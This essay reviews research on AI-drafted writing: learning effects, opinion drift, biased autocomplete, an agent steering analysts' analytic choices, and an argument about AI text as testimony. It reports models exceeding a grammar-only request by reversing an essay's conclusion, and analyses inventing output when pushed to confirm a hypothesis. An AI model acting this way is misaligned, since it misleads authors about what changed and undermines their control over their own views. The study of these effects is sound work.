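Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, they scored 0.14 below those students when writing unaided and 0.24 below on the test. The author claim predicts this pattern. However, this group was only 9% of the users, or six or seven people, and they chose to work this way, so they may have cared less about the subject to begin with. The results of students who both had ChatGPT do the work and used it to understand the subject count against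 any strong version of the claim. An AI-text detector, Pangram, classified 57% of their first essays as AI-generated, yet a week later their test scores were 0.28 standard deviations above those of students without AI, though that estimate is also very uncertain. Having a model write much of an essay may do little harm to someone who also uses it to understand the subject.

Contractor and Reyes explain these results with a simple model in which a student divides effort between research and writing. Both build knowledge, and a better essay needs good writing and knowledge of the subject. If AI acts as a tutor, each minute of research teaches more, so the student has a reason to do more of it. If AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, so the student has less reason to research or write. The students' behavior roughly fit this model, as those who had AI do the work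 spent 32% less time reading and searching than those who used it for explanations, and they stopped earlier. That counts against the idea that people automatically put the time they save into the subject, at least when they have little reason to.

The model also predicts that people will let the AI write for them once its essay is good enough compared with their own. The students used GPT-4o in spring 2025. With an AI that wrote much better, more of them might have asked for the essay instead of explanations.

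Other trials also suggest that how people use the tool matters. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor, for example by having it withhold answers or by requiring notes. In four, this raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations, and in two it did not. Shen and Tamkin found in 2026 that programmers who used AI while learning unfamiliar software did substantially worse on a later unaided test, though those who asked for explanations of the code did better than those who simply delegated.

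*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested explanation directly. Adults replied to a work email about a problem, with or without AI. They then had to explain, without help, what caused the problem to an imagined boss who hadn't read the reply. Contractor and Reyes report that the less educated participants kept some of the benefit of AI in this follow-up. This is mildly encouraging for AI drafting, although explaining an email a few minutes later is an easy test.

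### Thinking first and using the model afterwards

An author might keep more of the benefit by thinking the subject through before the model writes anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 office and professional workers each write two briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used an interface that asked them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft.

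These participants wrote better briefs, and they kept the advantage on the second brief, when the interface no longer prompted them. Three days later, they also remembered more about the topics. Because a model drafted for both groups, the improvement must have come from what people did around the drafting. This supports the defenders' view that people can do at least some of the useful thinking without writing the sentences themselves. It doesn't show how much, since nobody in the experiment wrote without AI. Better recall is also a fairly modest gain, because we would expect people to remember a topic they had written about.

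Kewenig and colleagues describe two other experiments on the order of work. In one, students had to come up with their own ideas before consulting a model. They did no better at first, but they improved most on a later task without AI. In the other, people who had enough time and began without free access to a model remembered the material better and produced better work. These results fit Kosmyna's remark about timing much better than her own fourth session does. A third experiment weakens the case for having everyone write first. Participants who practised with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples put in less effort, yet they later wrote better cover letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors. They had learned from reading good examples, at least for a standard type of document.

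People who work back and forth with a model may also lose track of which ideas were theirs. Zindulka and colleagues, whose experiment Kewenig and colleagues also report, had people produce and develop ideas with and without AI. A week later, participants were worse at remembering which ideas were theirs and which were the AI's, and the drop was largest where the two had worked together. A researcher who works this way may understand an argument well but misjudge how much of it they worked out themselves.

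### Why writers may not notice what they are missing

If only some parts of the work bring the benefit, authors can keep those parts and hand over the rest only if they recognise useful struggle as it happens. Tim Requarth argues in The Transmitter that they can't, citing research into "desirable difficulties", conditions that make learning feel harder but improve it. Besides the experiment on painters' styles, he cites research in which students said they learned more from polished lectures than from active participation in class, although they had learned less from the lectures. Postal workers who spread their training out performed better than colleagues who had fewer, longer sessions, but were less satisfied with the training.

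Requarth thinks that even a neuroscientist, who knows a lot about brains, is no better than anyone else at judging whether the last hour of frustration was worthwhile. He also describes a 2021 Harvard experiment in which people made decisions with AI advice. They relied on the advice less blindly when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it, or had to wait for it, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced blind reliance. Kewenig and colleagues similarly found that the workers who had to plan first wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful.

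The Middlebury results support him only partly. Students with AI learned more but didn't rate their knowledge any higher, so they hadn't noticed the gain. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 points, when the actual effect was 3.9. But students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0. People with some experience of a tool may judge its effect fairly well on average, even if many of them are wrong about their own case.

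Requarth's conclusion that writers can't monitor themselves in this way goes further than his evidence. The experiments show that people judge badly when they go by how learning feels. A writer can instead use a test that doesn't depend on feelings, such as closing the model's draft and explaining aloud why the conclusion follows. But someone who already has a serviceable paragraph has little reason to bother. Requarth therefore puts more faith in shared norms than in individual judgement. His faculty voted to prohibit AI for thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing they couldn't enforce the ban, to show students that the work was worth doing themselves.

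### From students to working researchers

These trials are an imperfect substitute for direct evidence on working scientists, which Requarth couldn't find. Most participants spent less than an hour on a subject somebody else had chosen. A researcher has often worked on a project for months before writing the post, so they may learn less from drafting. But a researcher with a new argument can't look up the right answer, as a student confused about carbon capture can, and needs drafting to find any flaws in the argument. None of these experiments asked participants to find flaws in an argument of their own.

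The closest evidence on experts concerns patent lawyers. Contractor and Reyes report that in a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues, senior lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better afterwards without it, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to compare the assistant's draft with the one they would have written. The result may not carry over to research posts, which don't follow strict conventions as patents do. If it does, newcomers to a field stand to lose the most from AI drafting, or at least to gain the least. Requarth would also protect first papers, first grants and qualifying exams from AI, but for a different reason. He thinks the struggle probably matters most early in a career.

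The author claim is about what somebody understands after writing a particular post, so testing it wouldn't take a decade-long trial. Researchers who each had several posts planned could toss a coin for each post to decide whether a model would draft it. A month later, a colleague who didn't know which posts the model had drafted could question them about every post. Each researcher's answers about their hand-written posts would be compared with their answers about the AI-drafted ones, so a few dozen volunteers might be enough to detect a large effect.

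## Experiments on whether the views remain the author's

A researcher could answer every question about an AI-drafted post and still have taken its opinions from the model. Authors who use AI drafting often say that the ideas are their own and only the words came from the model. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, describes an investor and a university provost who both defended newspaper columns in roughly this way after an AI-text detector scored the columns as entirely AI-generated. He expects to hear this claim much more often and asks whether a person can know that it is true.

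Experiments have looked for two problems. The first is that the published text may say something the author doesn't believe, because the model changed it and the author didn't notice. Asking the author a few questions would usually expose the mismatch. The second is that the author may believe what the text says only because the model proposed it, and will then defend the view sincerely when questioned.

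### Essays that stop taking sides

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Of the 55, 28 said the model had generated less than 40% of their text, which the team checked against the chat logs. The team counted these 28 as light users, including 12 who refused to have the model generate any text, and the other 27 as heavy users.

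A different model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay argued for the proposition, argued against it or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to about 34%, for example. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 60.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey what they thought. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how heavily to use it, and people with no strong opinion about money may be happier to let a model write about it. The questionnaires covered attitudes to language models, creativity and how well the output suited the writer, but didn't record each person's view of money for comparison with the essay.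 Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would have avoided self-selection, though it would also have diluted any effect.

The heavy users handed in essays that they rated as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. Their essays contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

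A drift towards neutrality would especially harm a research post, because forum readers want to know what the author believes and how strongly. Suppose a researcher thinks a method is a dead end, but the model writes that it "has both strengths and limitations". If the researcher checks the draft only for accuracy, they will leave the sentence in because it is true, and readers won't learn that the researcher thinks the method is a dead end.

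### When the model only corrects the grammar

Many authors would say they avoid this risk by writing the draft themselves and using a model only to tidy it. To test this, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The team gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students' own. They tried five instructions, ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

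The team measured how far each essay had moved using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a program computes from texts. The program is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Each essay is then a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a revision is an arrow from the first draft to the second. The team drew a flat map that kept only the two directions in which the essays varied most. On this map, the students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer, nearly parallel, and ended in a region that contained no student essays. The shift was largest when a model completed or expanded an essay, but it was still substantial when the model was told to correct grammar. The pattern held for all three companies' models and for several embedding programs.

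These arrows may reflect changes in style as well as changes of opinion, because embeddings respond to vocabulary, tone and formality as well as to claims. The models changed the style a great deal. Even when asked for minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. An essay rewritten as formal prose could move far across the map even if its argument stayed the same. The map also shows the directions of greatest variation among the essays plotted, so it would tend to display any consistent difference between human and machine style. Conversely, a model could reverse an essay's conclusion by deleting the word "not" and barely move the essay on the map, because embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation.

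Embedding distance can show that models revise more heavily and more uniformly than people do, but someone has to read the essays to find out whether the meaning changed. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. In another essay, GPT-5-mini reduced a list of four objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect, though it had been asked for a general revision.

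Abdulhai and colleagues write that models often changed the conclusion in this way, but they support this with examples rather than a count, which would be stronger evidence than the arrows. Models asked to fix only the grammar had usually also been given the expert's comments, and in some of these the expert asked for better evidence or reasoning. The comments may explain some of the changes but not all of them, because the team found that leaving them out made the models' essays more alike, not less. All three models were also small and cheap, and today's best models may be better at correcting only the grammar when asked.

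Review should work fairly well here, because the author still has the original sentence and software can mark every change between the two versions. Anyone who looked at the reversed comparison about self-driving cars would probably see that it was wrong, partly because the new sentence contradicts itself. But an author who asked for grammar corrections may expect nothing else and accept all the changes at once. Someone who drafts from a one-line prompt has a worse problem, because they have no earlier version to compare with the model's.

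The same paper includes some evidence about professionals. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, prohibited AI-generated peer reviews, but the detector Pangram classified 21% of the reviews for 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that had received one human-written and one AI-generated review. Reproducibility came up more than twice as often in the AI-generated reviews, while human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. The AI-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. (In the paper's abstract this gap is a full point, which the averages don't support.) Senior colleagues could see each reviewer's name, so reviewers had a good reason to check that the text matched their judgement. But someone who breaks a rule to save time on a review probably doesn't edit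 the result carefully, so this is weak evidence about authors who do.

### Writing with an assistant that takes a side

None of these comparisons can show whether the writers changed their minds. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the team had configured to suggest text as they wrote, arguing either that social media is good or that it is bad. Afterwards, the writers answered a survey about their attitudes, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

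*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. Because the experimenters chose which side the assistant took, the writers' existing views can't easily explain the result.

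Much the same team then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in total. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues first reported them in a 2024 preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, and Science Advances published the work under a new title in March 2026. The topics were more contentious this time. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, they included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should be able to vote. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware that its suggestions were biased.

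The shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is an eighth of the range, which wouldn't turn a firm opponent of the death penalty into a supporter but might move someone near the middle to the other side. The same summary says attitudes shifted even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. If so, reading a suggestion may influence an author who rejects it.

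Telling participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci said this was a surprise, since both methods had protected people against misinformation in earlier research. A possible reason is that people warned about misinformation can look for false statements. One-sided suggestions may contain none, and knowing that an assistant is biased doesn't give people the arguments it left out.

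A complete AI draft might influence its author more than these suggestions did, or less. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender bias, cites earlier research in which paragraph-long suggestions affected people's opinions more than shorter ones, which suggests a full draft would have more influence. But in the Williams-Ceci experiments, some people were simply given arguments written in advance, and these changed opinions less than the assistant did, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports. The researchers think the assistant is more persuasive because people partly write the biased view themselves, and writing in favour of a position can change what a person believes. An author who is handed a finished draft is in some ways more like the reader of a prepared argument. If the researchers are right, working sentence by sentence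 with a model could affect an author's opinions more than delegating the whole post, even though the author writes more of it.

These writers were also discussing public controversies and had probably heard many of the arguments before. A researcher usually knows far more about a post's subject than a model's suggestions contain, which should make the suggestions less persuasive. But the researcher may not have a settled opinion on a question nobody has written about, which could make the suggestions more persuasive.

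### Analysts and the agent's coin toss

The most relevant experiment for researchers is reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. It tested the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand tasks to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The participants were 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. In a task that took about an hour, each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the programme to all the farms or discontinue it.

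The analysis required four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), a data scientist's commentary on the experiment, sets out the options. For each analyst and each decision, the experimenters in effect tossed a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, without telling the analyst. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and give way if the evidence went against it.

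An analyst who paid no attention to the agent would still have agreed with the coin half the time. In fact the analysts agreed with it 86% of the time. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figure for each decision:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
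| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce, or all equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By their adjusted yields, or by how much their yields changed | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | The whole membership, or only farms in the programme | 81% |

Some of the analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. So they were often giving up a view they already held, rather than accepting a suggestion because they didn't care how to weight imaginary farms.

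The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, says that 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured extending it, and 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In the main statistical model, this effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, even on the more lenient one-sided test (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had a numerical estimate of the programme's benefit and a stated threshold to compare it with, so there was less to argue about.

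But the estimate itself depended on the earlier choices. Among analysts who chose to extend or discontinue the programme, always guessing the more common recommendation would be right 61% of the time. Knowing only which options the coin had assigned to the agent would raise that to 82%. This calculation was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that an adviser can influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing what people measure beforehand.

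Something similar could happen with the lie-detection probe from the earlier example. A post about it could open with the 95% of lies it caught, or with the calculation that nearly all its alarms would be false if lies were rare. Both figures are correct, and a researcher could defend either opening. If a model chooses the first, the post becomes a report of a promising tool, and the author may then write a conclusion that fits.

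### Whether following good advice means giving up your judgement

*Studio Anthropic*, from the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, objects that the 86% sounds worse than it is, because both options were defensible each time and accepting a sound argument isn't the same as giving up your intellectual independence. People often change their minds after talking to colleagues, and we usually admire them for it.

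This is a good objection, because the experiment had no human adviser to compare with the agent, and the analysts might have followed a confident colleague just as often. They also gained from using the agent, taking a median of 65 minutes, while 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI took 90. Three of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11, although the 11 were less experienced.

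Still, if the coin had landed the other way, the analysts would have heard an equally honest case for the other option, and most of them would apparently have accepted it. If an argument persuades people only because they heard it first, or heard nothing against it, their agreement is little evidence that its conclusion is right. An analyst who accepts the argument does hold the view, but readers also want to know how carefully the author reached it, and the author's agreement is much weaker evidence of that than it appears. The number of authors using the same model also matters. If ten researchers independently prefer one measure of success, that is some reason to prefer it too, but if one model recommended it to all ten, their agreement may count as only one opinion.

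The experimenters had assigned and strengthened the agent's preferences, so an ordinary model might push less hard. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, similarly warns that its findings may not apply to more neutral tools. But Abdulhai and colleagues report that all three models that edited the students' essays moved them towards support for self-driving cars, even though nobody had assigned the models a side.

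A model may also pick up a preference from its user. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) had four models carry out nearly 5,000 data analyses under different instructions and checked whether each analysis was valid. About 23% failed under neutral instructions, for reasons such as invented output or answering the wrong question, compared with 57% when the instructions strongly encouraged the model to confirm a hypothesis. A researcher who tells the model what the post should conclude will probably get a draft that matches their views. The views remain the author's, but the author has lost a chance to find out that they are wrong.

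### Can authors tell which judgements were theirs?

After the task, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices. 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of those who completed the final questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the people who gave it more of the credit. The feeling of ownership is therefore weak evidence of who made the decision.

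The 15% figure is less damning than it looks, because someone asked why they chose yield per hectare will naturally give the reason rather than how they came across it. A person can know where an argument came from without mentioning it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. But even with perfect honesty and memory, they could not know what they would have decided without the agent.

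Concentrating while using AI doesn't rule out being influenced by it. In The Transmitter, Requarth describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for comments on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence, because her "mind is active" and she doesn't feel bound by the comments. Requarth admits he applies the same test when he asks a model for an outline or a counterargument. But the people in the co-writing experiments who moved towards the assistant's position mostly didn't feel influenced either. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it affected them. An author's statement that the ideas are their own has the same weakness, even when it is sincere.

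### How much careful review can do

Careful authors don't accept everything a model offers. The investor in Requarth's essay stressed that he had rejected many of the AI's suggestions, and there is no reason to think such rejections are worthless. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, people who used the model lightly, mostly for information or advice, wrote essays that resembled those of people without AI, and felt just as strongly that the essays were in their own voice. Because they chose to use it lightly, they may have been more confident writers to begin with, but their results are what defenders of careful use would predict.

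Rejecting suggestions removes only what the author dislikes. In *Reactive Writers*, people accepted only ideas they agreed with, as a careful reviewer should, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant presented. An author who rejects nine of a model's ten arguments may still have missed an eleventh that would have changed the post.

Even choosing between alternatives can give a false sense of control if the model also chose the alternatives. The forum post *outrunning your headlights* describes this in AI-led data analysis, where the model presents its recommended option alongside weak ones. The post also reports that it was hard to stay critical when the easiest course was always to press Enter and continue. Accepting the recommendation is much quicker than working out a serious alternative, which might take an afternoon.

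So what an author does before seeing the model's version probably matters more than how critically they review it. Analysts who had already taken a position kept it in about 40% of the cases where the agent opposed them, while analysts in general departed from the agent's preference only 14% of the time. Those who had taken a position may have been more knowledgeable or more stubborn, so we can't attribute the whole difference to their early commitment. But the result fits the Harvard experiment in which committing to an answer first reduced blind reliance on AI advice.

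For a research post, this would mean writing down the main conclusion, how confident the author is and the strongest objection they see, then comparing the draft with those notes. An author who had written "dead end, about 80% sure" would notice that the draft was neutral. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest having the agent argue for both options, and deciding in advance which decisions people must make themselves. Turner proposes instructing the agent to point out each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These suggestions are sensible, but warnings seemed sensible too, and the experiments so far haven't tested whether the suggestions work.

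The earlier a model gets involved, the more an author needs such precautions. A researcher who has finished the analysis, settled on the claims and outlined every step in detail has already made most of the decisions that the agent influenced in Anthropic's experiment. The students' essays are a better comparison for that researcher, and checking the changes line by line should catch most distortions of meaning. A researcher who discusses the project with a model from the beginning, and later asks it for a draft, is much closer to the analysts in Anthropic's experiment. The model may already have helped choose the question, the measure and the objections worth answering before there is a draft to review.

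Requarth first tried drafting with Claude while preparing *Feels like thinking*, and promised to publish a separate account of which words, editorial decisions and ideas came from Claude. A saved conversation is better evidence of this than memory. It can show that the model mentioned an argument first, but not whether the author would have thought of it without the model.

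## "LLM-generated text is not testimony": the argument about readers

Readers may have reason to object to an AI-drafted post even when every view in it is the author's own. The fullest argument for this is *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. LessWrong's moderators recommended it to the whole site, and their later rule on AI text rests on much the same argument.

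The essay is long and often angry, but its main argument is fairly short:

1. Readers care about the thinking that produced a text, as well as the text itself.
2. Having the text doesn't make that thinking irrelevant. Two people can publish identical words after thinking quite differently, and readers should sometimes respond to them differently.
3. People who assert something in public stake some reputation on it and remain open to questions about it.
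4. When someone posts a model's text under their own name, nobody has done the thinking it seems to express, and nobody has asserted its claims in this sense.
5. So people shouldn't share such text as if someone had written it, and readers shouldn't read it that way.

TsviBT wants to reach an author's thinking, including the possibilities they rejected, what still confuses them and where they are least confident. He would even welcome a literally false sentence from someone struggling to express something true, because he might be able to work out what they meant.

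By reputation he means the everyday way most people trust some friends about mathematics and others about handling a quarrel, and adjust that trust as those friends turn out to be right or wrong. Readers also need to know where a claim came from. In his example, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David has only one witness. Authors who took a claim from the same model would likewise count as one witness.

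### How identical texts can differ

Two identical texts can differ in value because of where they came from, even though the reader sees only the text. A commenter on the essay illustrated this with two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim in number theory. Anyone can easily verify the number, so the post would be just as valuable if a model had generated it. The other post collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. It would be worthless if a model had generated the accounts, even if no reader could tell.

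In reply to another commenter, TsviBT mentioned the Monty Hall problem, which illustrates this. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. If the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. If the host opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time. The contestant sees the same thing in both cases, but what they should infer from it depends on how the host chose the door.

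The sentence "I was surprised that the effect disappeared" is a similar case. A careful researcher writes it only after being surprised, while a model may write it because research posts often contain such sentences. The other commenter objected that two texts don't match by luck, so some process must have shaped both, and that process is what matters. This is convincing for a long, intricate argument. But as TsviBT replied, a text may contain very little relevant information, so a model could easily produce a lookalike.

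So the second step of the argument holds for some sentences and hardly matters for others. If readers can check a proof, its origin hardly affects whether they should believe it. Origin matters a great deal for reports of experience, judgements and statements of confidence, and a research post usually contains all of these. Commenters pointed to a curated LessWrong post that its author had drafted with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited substantially. The post included a remark about spending time online unsupervised as a teenager. The author later published his original draft, which contained the remark word for word, so the remark was honest, but readers couldn't have known this from the finished post.

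### Evidence or guarantee

In philosophy, "testimony" covers saying, telling or asserting something, not just giving evidence in court, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. Philosophers disagree about why being told something is a reason to believe it, and different parts of the essay depend on different answers.

One answer is that testimony is ordinary evidence. David Hume, quoted in the textbook chapter *Social Epistemology*, thought we trust it only because of our "observation of the veracity of human testimony". On this view, a speaker is like a barometer, which we trust because its readings have matched the weather. Schmitt (2010) calls this position evidentialism in *The Assurance View of Testimony*.

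Richard Moran defends a rival, the assurance view, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that people who tell you something take responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a different kind of reason from evidence. He starts from the fact that speakers choose what to say. Maitra and Nolan, in a 2008 draft of *Why Take Our Word For It?*, illustrate this with a barometer whose readings somebody enters by hand. Once we know that, we can't learn much about the air pressure from the readings until we know that person's intentions. Speech is always like this, because speakers intend to make us believe something. Moran writes that if speech were only evidence, it would be "doctored evidence", and he thinks the speaker's guarantee gives speech its special value.

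A guarantee has to be a free act. In a passage quoted in *Telling as Joint Action* (Lawlor 2019), Moran contrasts someone who blurts out a remark with someone whose words come from electrical stimulation of the brain. People are still answerable for what they blurt out, but the person under stimulation need not even understand the words. A model's draft that nobody has read is like the words produced by stimulation, because its user hasn't yet guaranteed anything. But posting it under one's own name is a free act, and readers will take it as a guarantee.

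If Moran is right, the essay's title is slightly wrong. As Schmitt explains, Moran thinks a guarantee is enough to give the hearer a reason for belief, but whether it is a good reason depends on the speaker's sincerity and care. Someone who posts unread AI text as their own is therefore giving testimony, but negligently. TsviBT seems to accept this in practice, since he doesn't let someone who posts a false claim escape blame by saying it was only AI slop.

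That refusal depends on the assurance view or something like it, because it is about what authors owe to people who believed them. Most of what he writes about reputation depends only on the evidence view, since a track record is evidence, and so is the discovery that Carol and Bob share a source. Maitra and Nolan treat even staking a reputation as evidence that a claim is true. His wish to see how an author thinks depends on neither view. A reader can infer from a muddled paragraph that its author is confused, even though the author never said so. That inference relies on prose being a sign of thought, whether or not anyone has given a guarantee.

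The assurance view has serious critics. In one of Maitra and Nolan's examples, Dean tells Irene that redback spiders are common in the area, and Aaron eavesdrops. Aaron seems to have as good a reason as Irene to believe it, though Dean gave him no assurance. This is especially awkward for Hinchman (2005). *Telling as Inviting to Trust* argues that telling someone something invites them to trust you, but Dean never invited Aaron. Schmitt accepts that a guarantee may give people a practical reason to trust a speaker, but denies that it is enough to give them a reason to think the claim is true. These objections do little to weaken the essay, because it can use the evidence view to explain what readers learn from a post and the idea of a guarantee to explain when they may complain about it.

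### Surprising, checked or unsurprising

TsviBT also presents a dilemma to anyone about to post a model's text. If the text contains something surprising and the author hasn't investigated it thoroughly, the author doesn't know enough to post it. If the author has investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

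His advice about surprising, unchecked text is the most convincing. A person who publishes such a claim as their own asks readers to rely on checking that nobody did, and "the model told me" is a poor excuse. In another example from Maitra and Nolan, Irene sends Dean down a shortcut that Betsy told her about, and they get lost. "But Betsy told me" doesn't excuse Irene, though it would help if she could add that Betsy had always given good directions. A poster could point to a model's record on the same kind of question, but a record on easy questions doesn't justify trusting a surprising answer to a hard one.

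There are exceptions, such as when a researcher posts an unchecked suggestion, clearly labelled, that someone with the right equipment could test. TsviBT is wary even of this, because people may be bad at judging when such suggestions are useful to others. He compares it to a friend repeatedly sending you articles only slightly related to your work.

The claim that someone who has checked a text could write a better one is much weaker. One commenter called it false, because making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. A researcher may spend a month verifying a result and still write a confusing account of it, particularly in a second language. TsviBT answers that authors can simply pour out the most interesting things they learned, which would be more fun for everyone. That may be true for readers who know the field well enough to fill in the gaps, but a newcomer may get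 nothing from it.

Still, polishing can do damage. A doctoral student in the comments described sending rough mathematical ideas to a supervisor, who had a model rewrite them and sent back the result. It looked more like an academic publication, but the student didn't find the garbled version helpful. The student needed the supervisor's own reaction to the ideas.

Whether a text is surprising depends on who reads it. An expert learns nothing from a clear explanation of a standard method, but it may save a student a week of work. TsviBT thinks repeating summaries of consensus does harm, because people who aren't thinking about what they repeat don't notice when it is false. This is a reason to check an introductory post carefully and cite its sources, rather than not to write one.

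TsviBT also suggests that people post the prompt instead of the text. Several commenters replied that a model won't give the same answer twice, and that useful text often comes out of a long conversation rather than a single prompt. He explained that he meant the author's own short version. Someone who would ask a model for three paragraphs on why countries have to enforce borders could just write that countries have to enforce borders. He has no objection if the author asks a model for concrete examples, verifies them and explains what they demonstrate, which covers a good deal of responsible AI use.

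The dilemma is most convincing when applied to a whole text. But many research posts combine a surprising result that the author has checked with background that experts already know. None of the dilemma's three parts shows that it would be a mistake for the author to write up the result and let a model draft the background.

### Most posts lie between the extremes

One commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, who had used Claude to tighten the comment, complained that the essay treats AI text as all or nothing, when most serious users work somewhere between asking for a synonym and posting whatever the model writes. TsviBT had already written that his objection weakens the more an author changes the text. But that makes his conclusion a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI text "categorically" fails to do what real text does.

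Another commenter thought that recent models are more reliable than most people, so mentioning them was a distraction and the advice should simply be to check dubious sources. People do repeat news they haven't checked, and TsviBT gives examples of doing so himself. He replied that much human speech fails in the way he describes, and that helping people think about this was one of his main aims. If human speech often fails this way, the essay gives no reason to judge an AI-drafted post more harshly than a careless human one. It does give a reason to be more suspicious of an unfamiliar post, because producing fluent text without thinking used to take some effort.

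Someone else said that everything in the essay also applies to anonymous posts. TsviBT disagreed, because a reader can ask an anonymous author a question and might get an answer.

A more damaging objection was that for most kinds of communication, what matters is whether the text matches the world. The commenter imagined a future "GPT-7" that writes a proof and has software check it, or predicts events better than human experts do, and would want to read its output in both cases. TsviBT largely agreed but listed exceptions, including personal experiences and hard-to-verify claims that rest on the author's special evidence or good theory. Many alignment posts make hard-to-verify claims, since nobody can yet test a forecast about future systems.

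### What has changed since 2025

Several commenters accused TsviBT of denying, without proof, that models have minds. He put a date on this premise, writing that "as of 2025" AI text doesn't have the right mental elements behind it. He accepts that models may have whatever states they need to use grammar or to know that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq, but he thinks they lack the deeper processes that generate concepts.

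Some of TsviBT's specific claims were already doubtful. He wrote that a model won't correct itself, run experiments or gain relevant new information. A commenter responded by describing a task in which GPT-5 had written code and corrected its own work. TsviBT replied that he meant investigation that leads to new and interesting concepts. By late 2026, models were working as agents for many hours at a time, running experiments and proving theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. It would now be wrong to claim that nothing a model writes is based on investigation. It is harder to settle whether models form new concepts as people do, but the case against AI drafting shouldn't depend on the answer.

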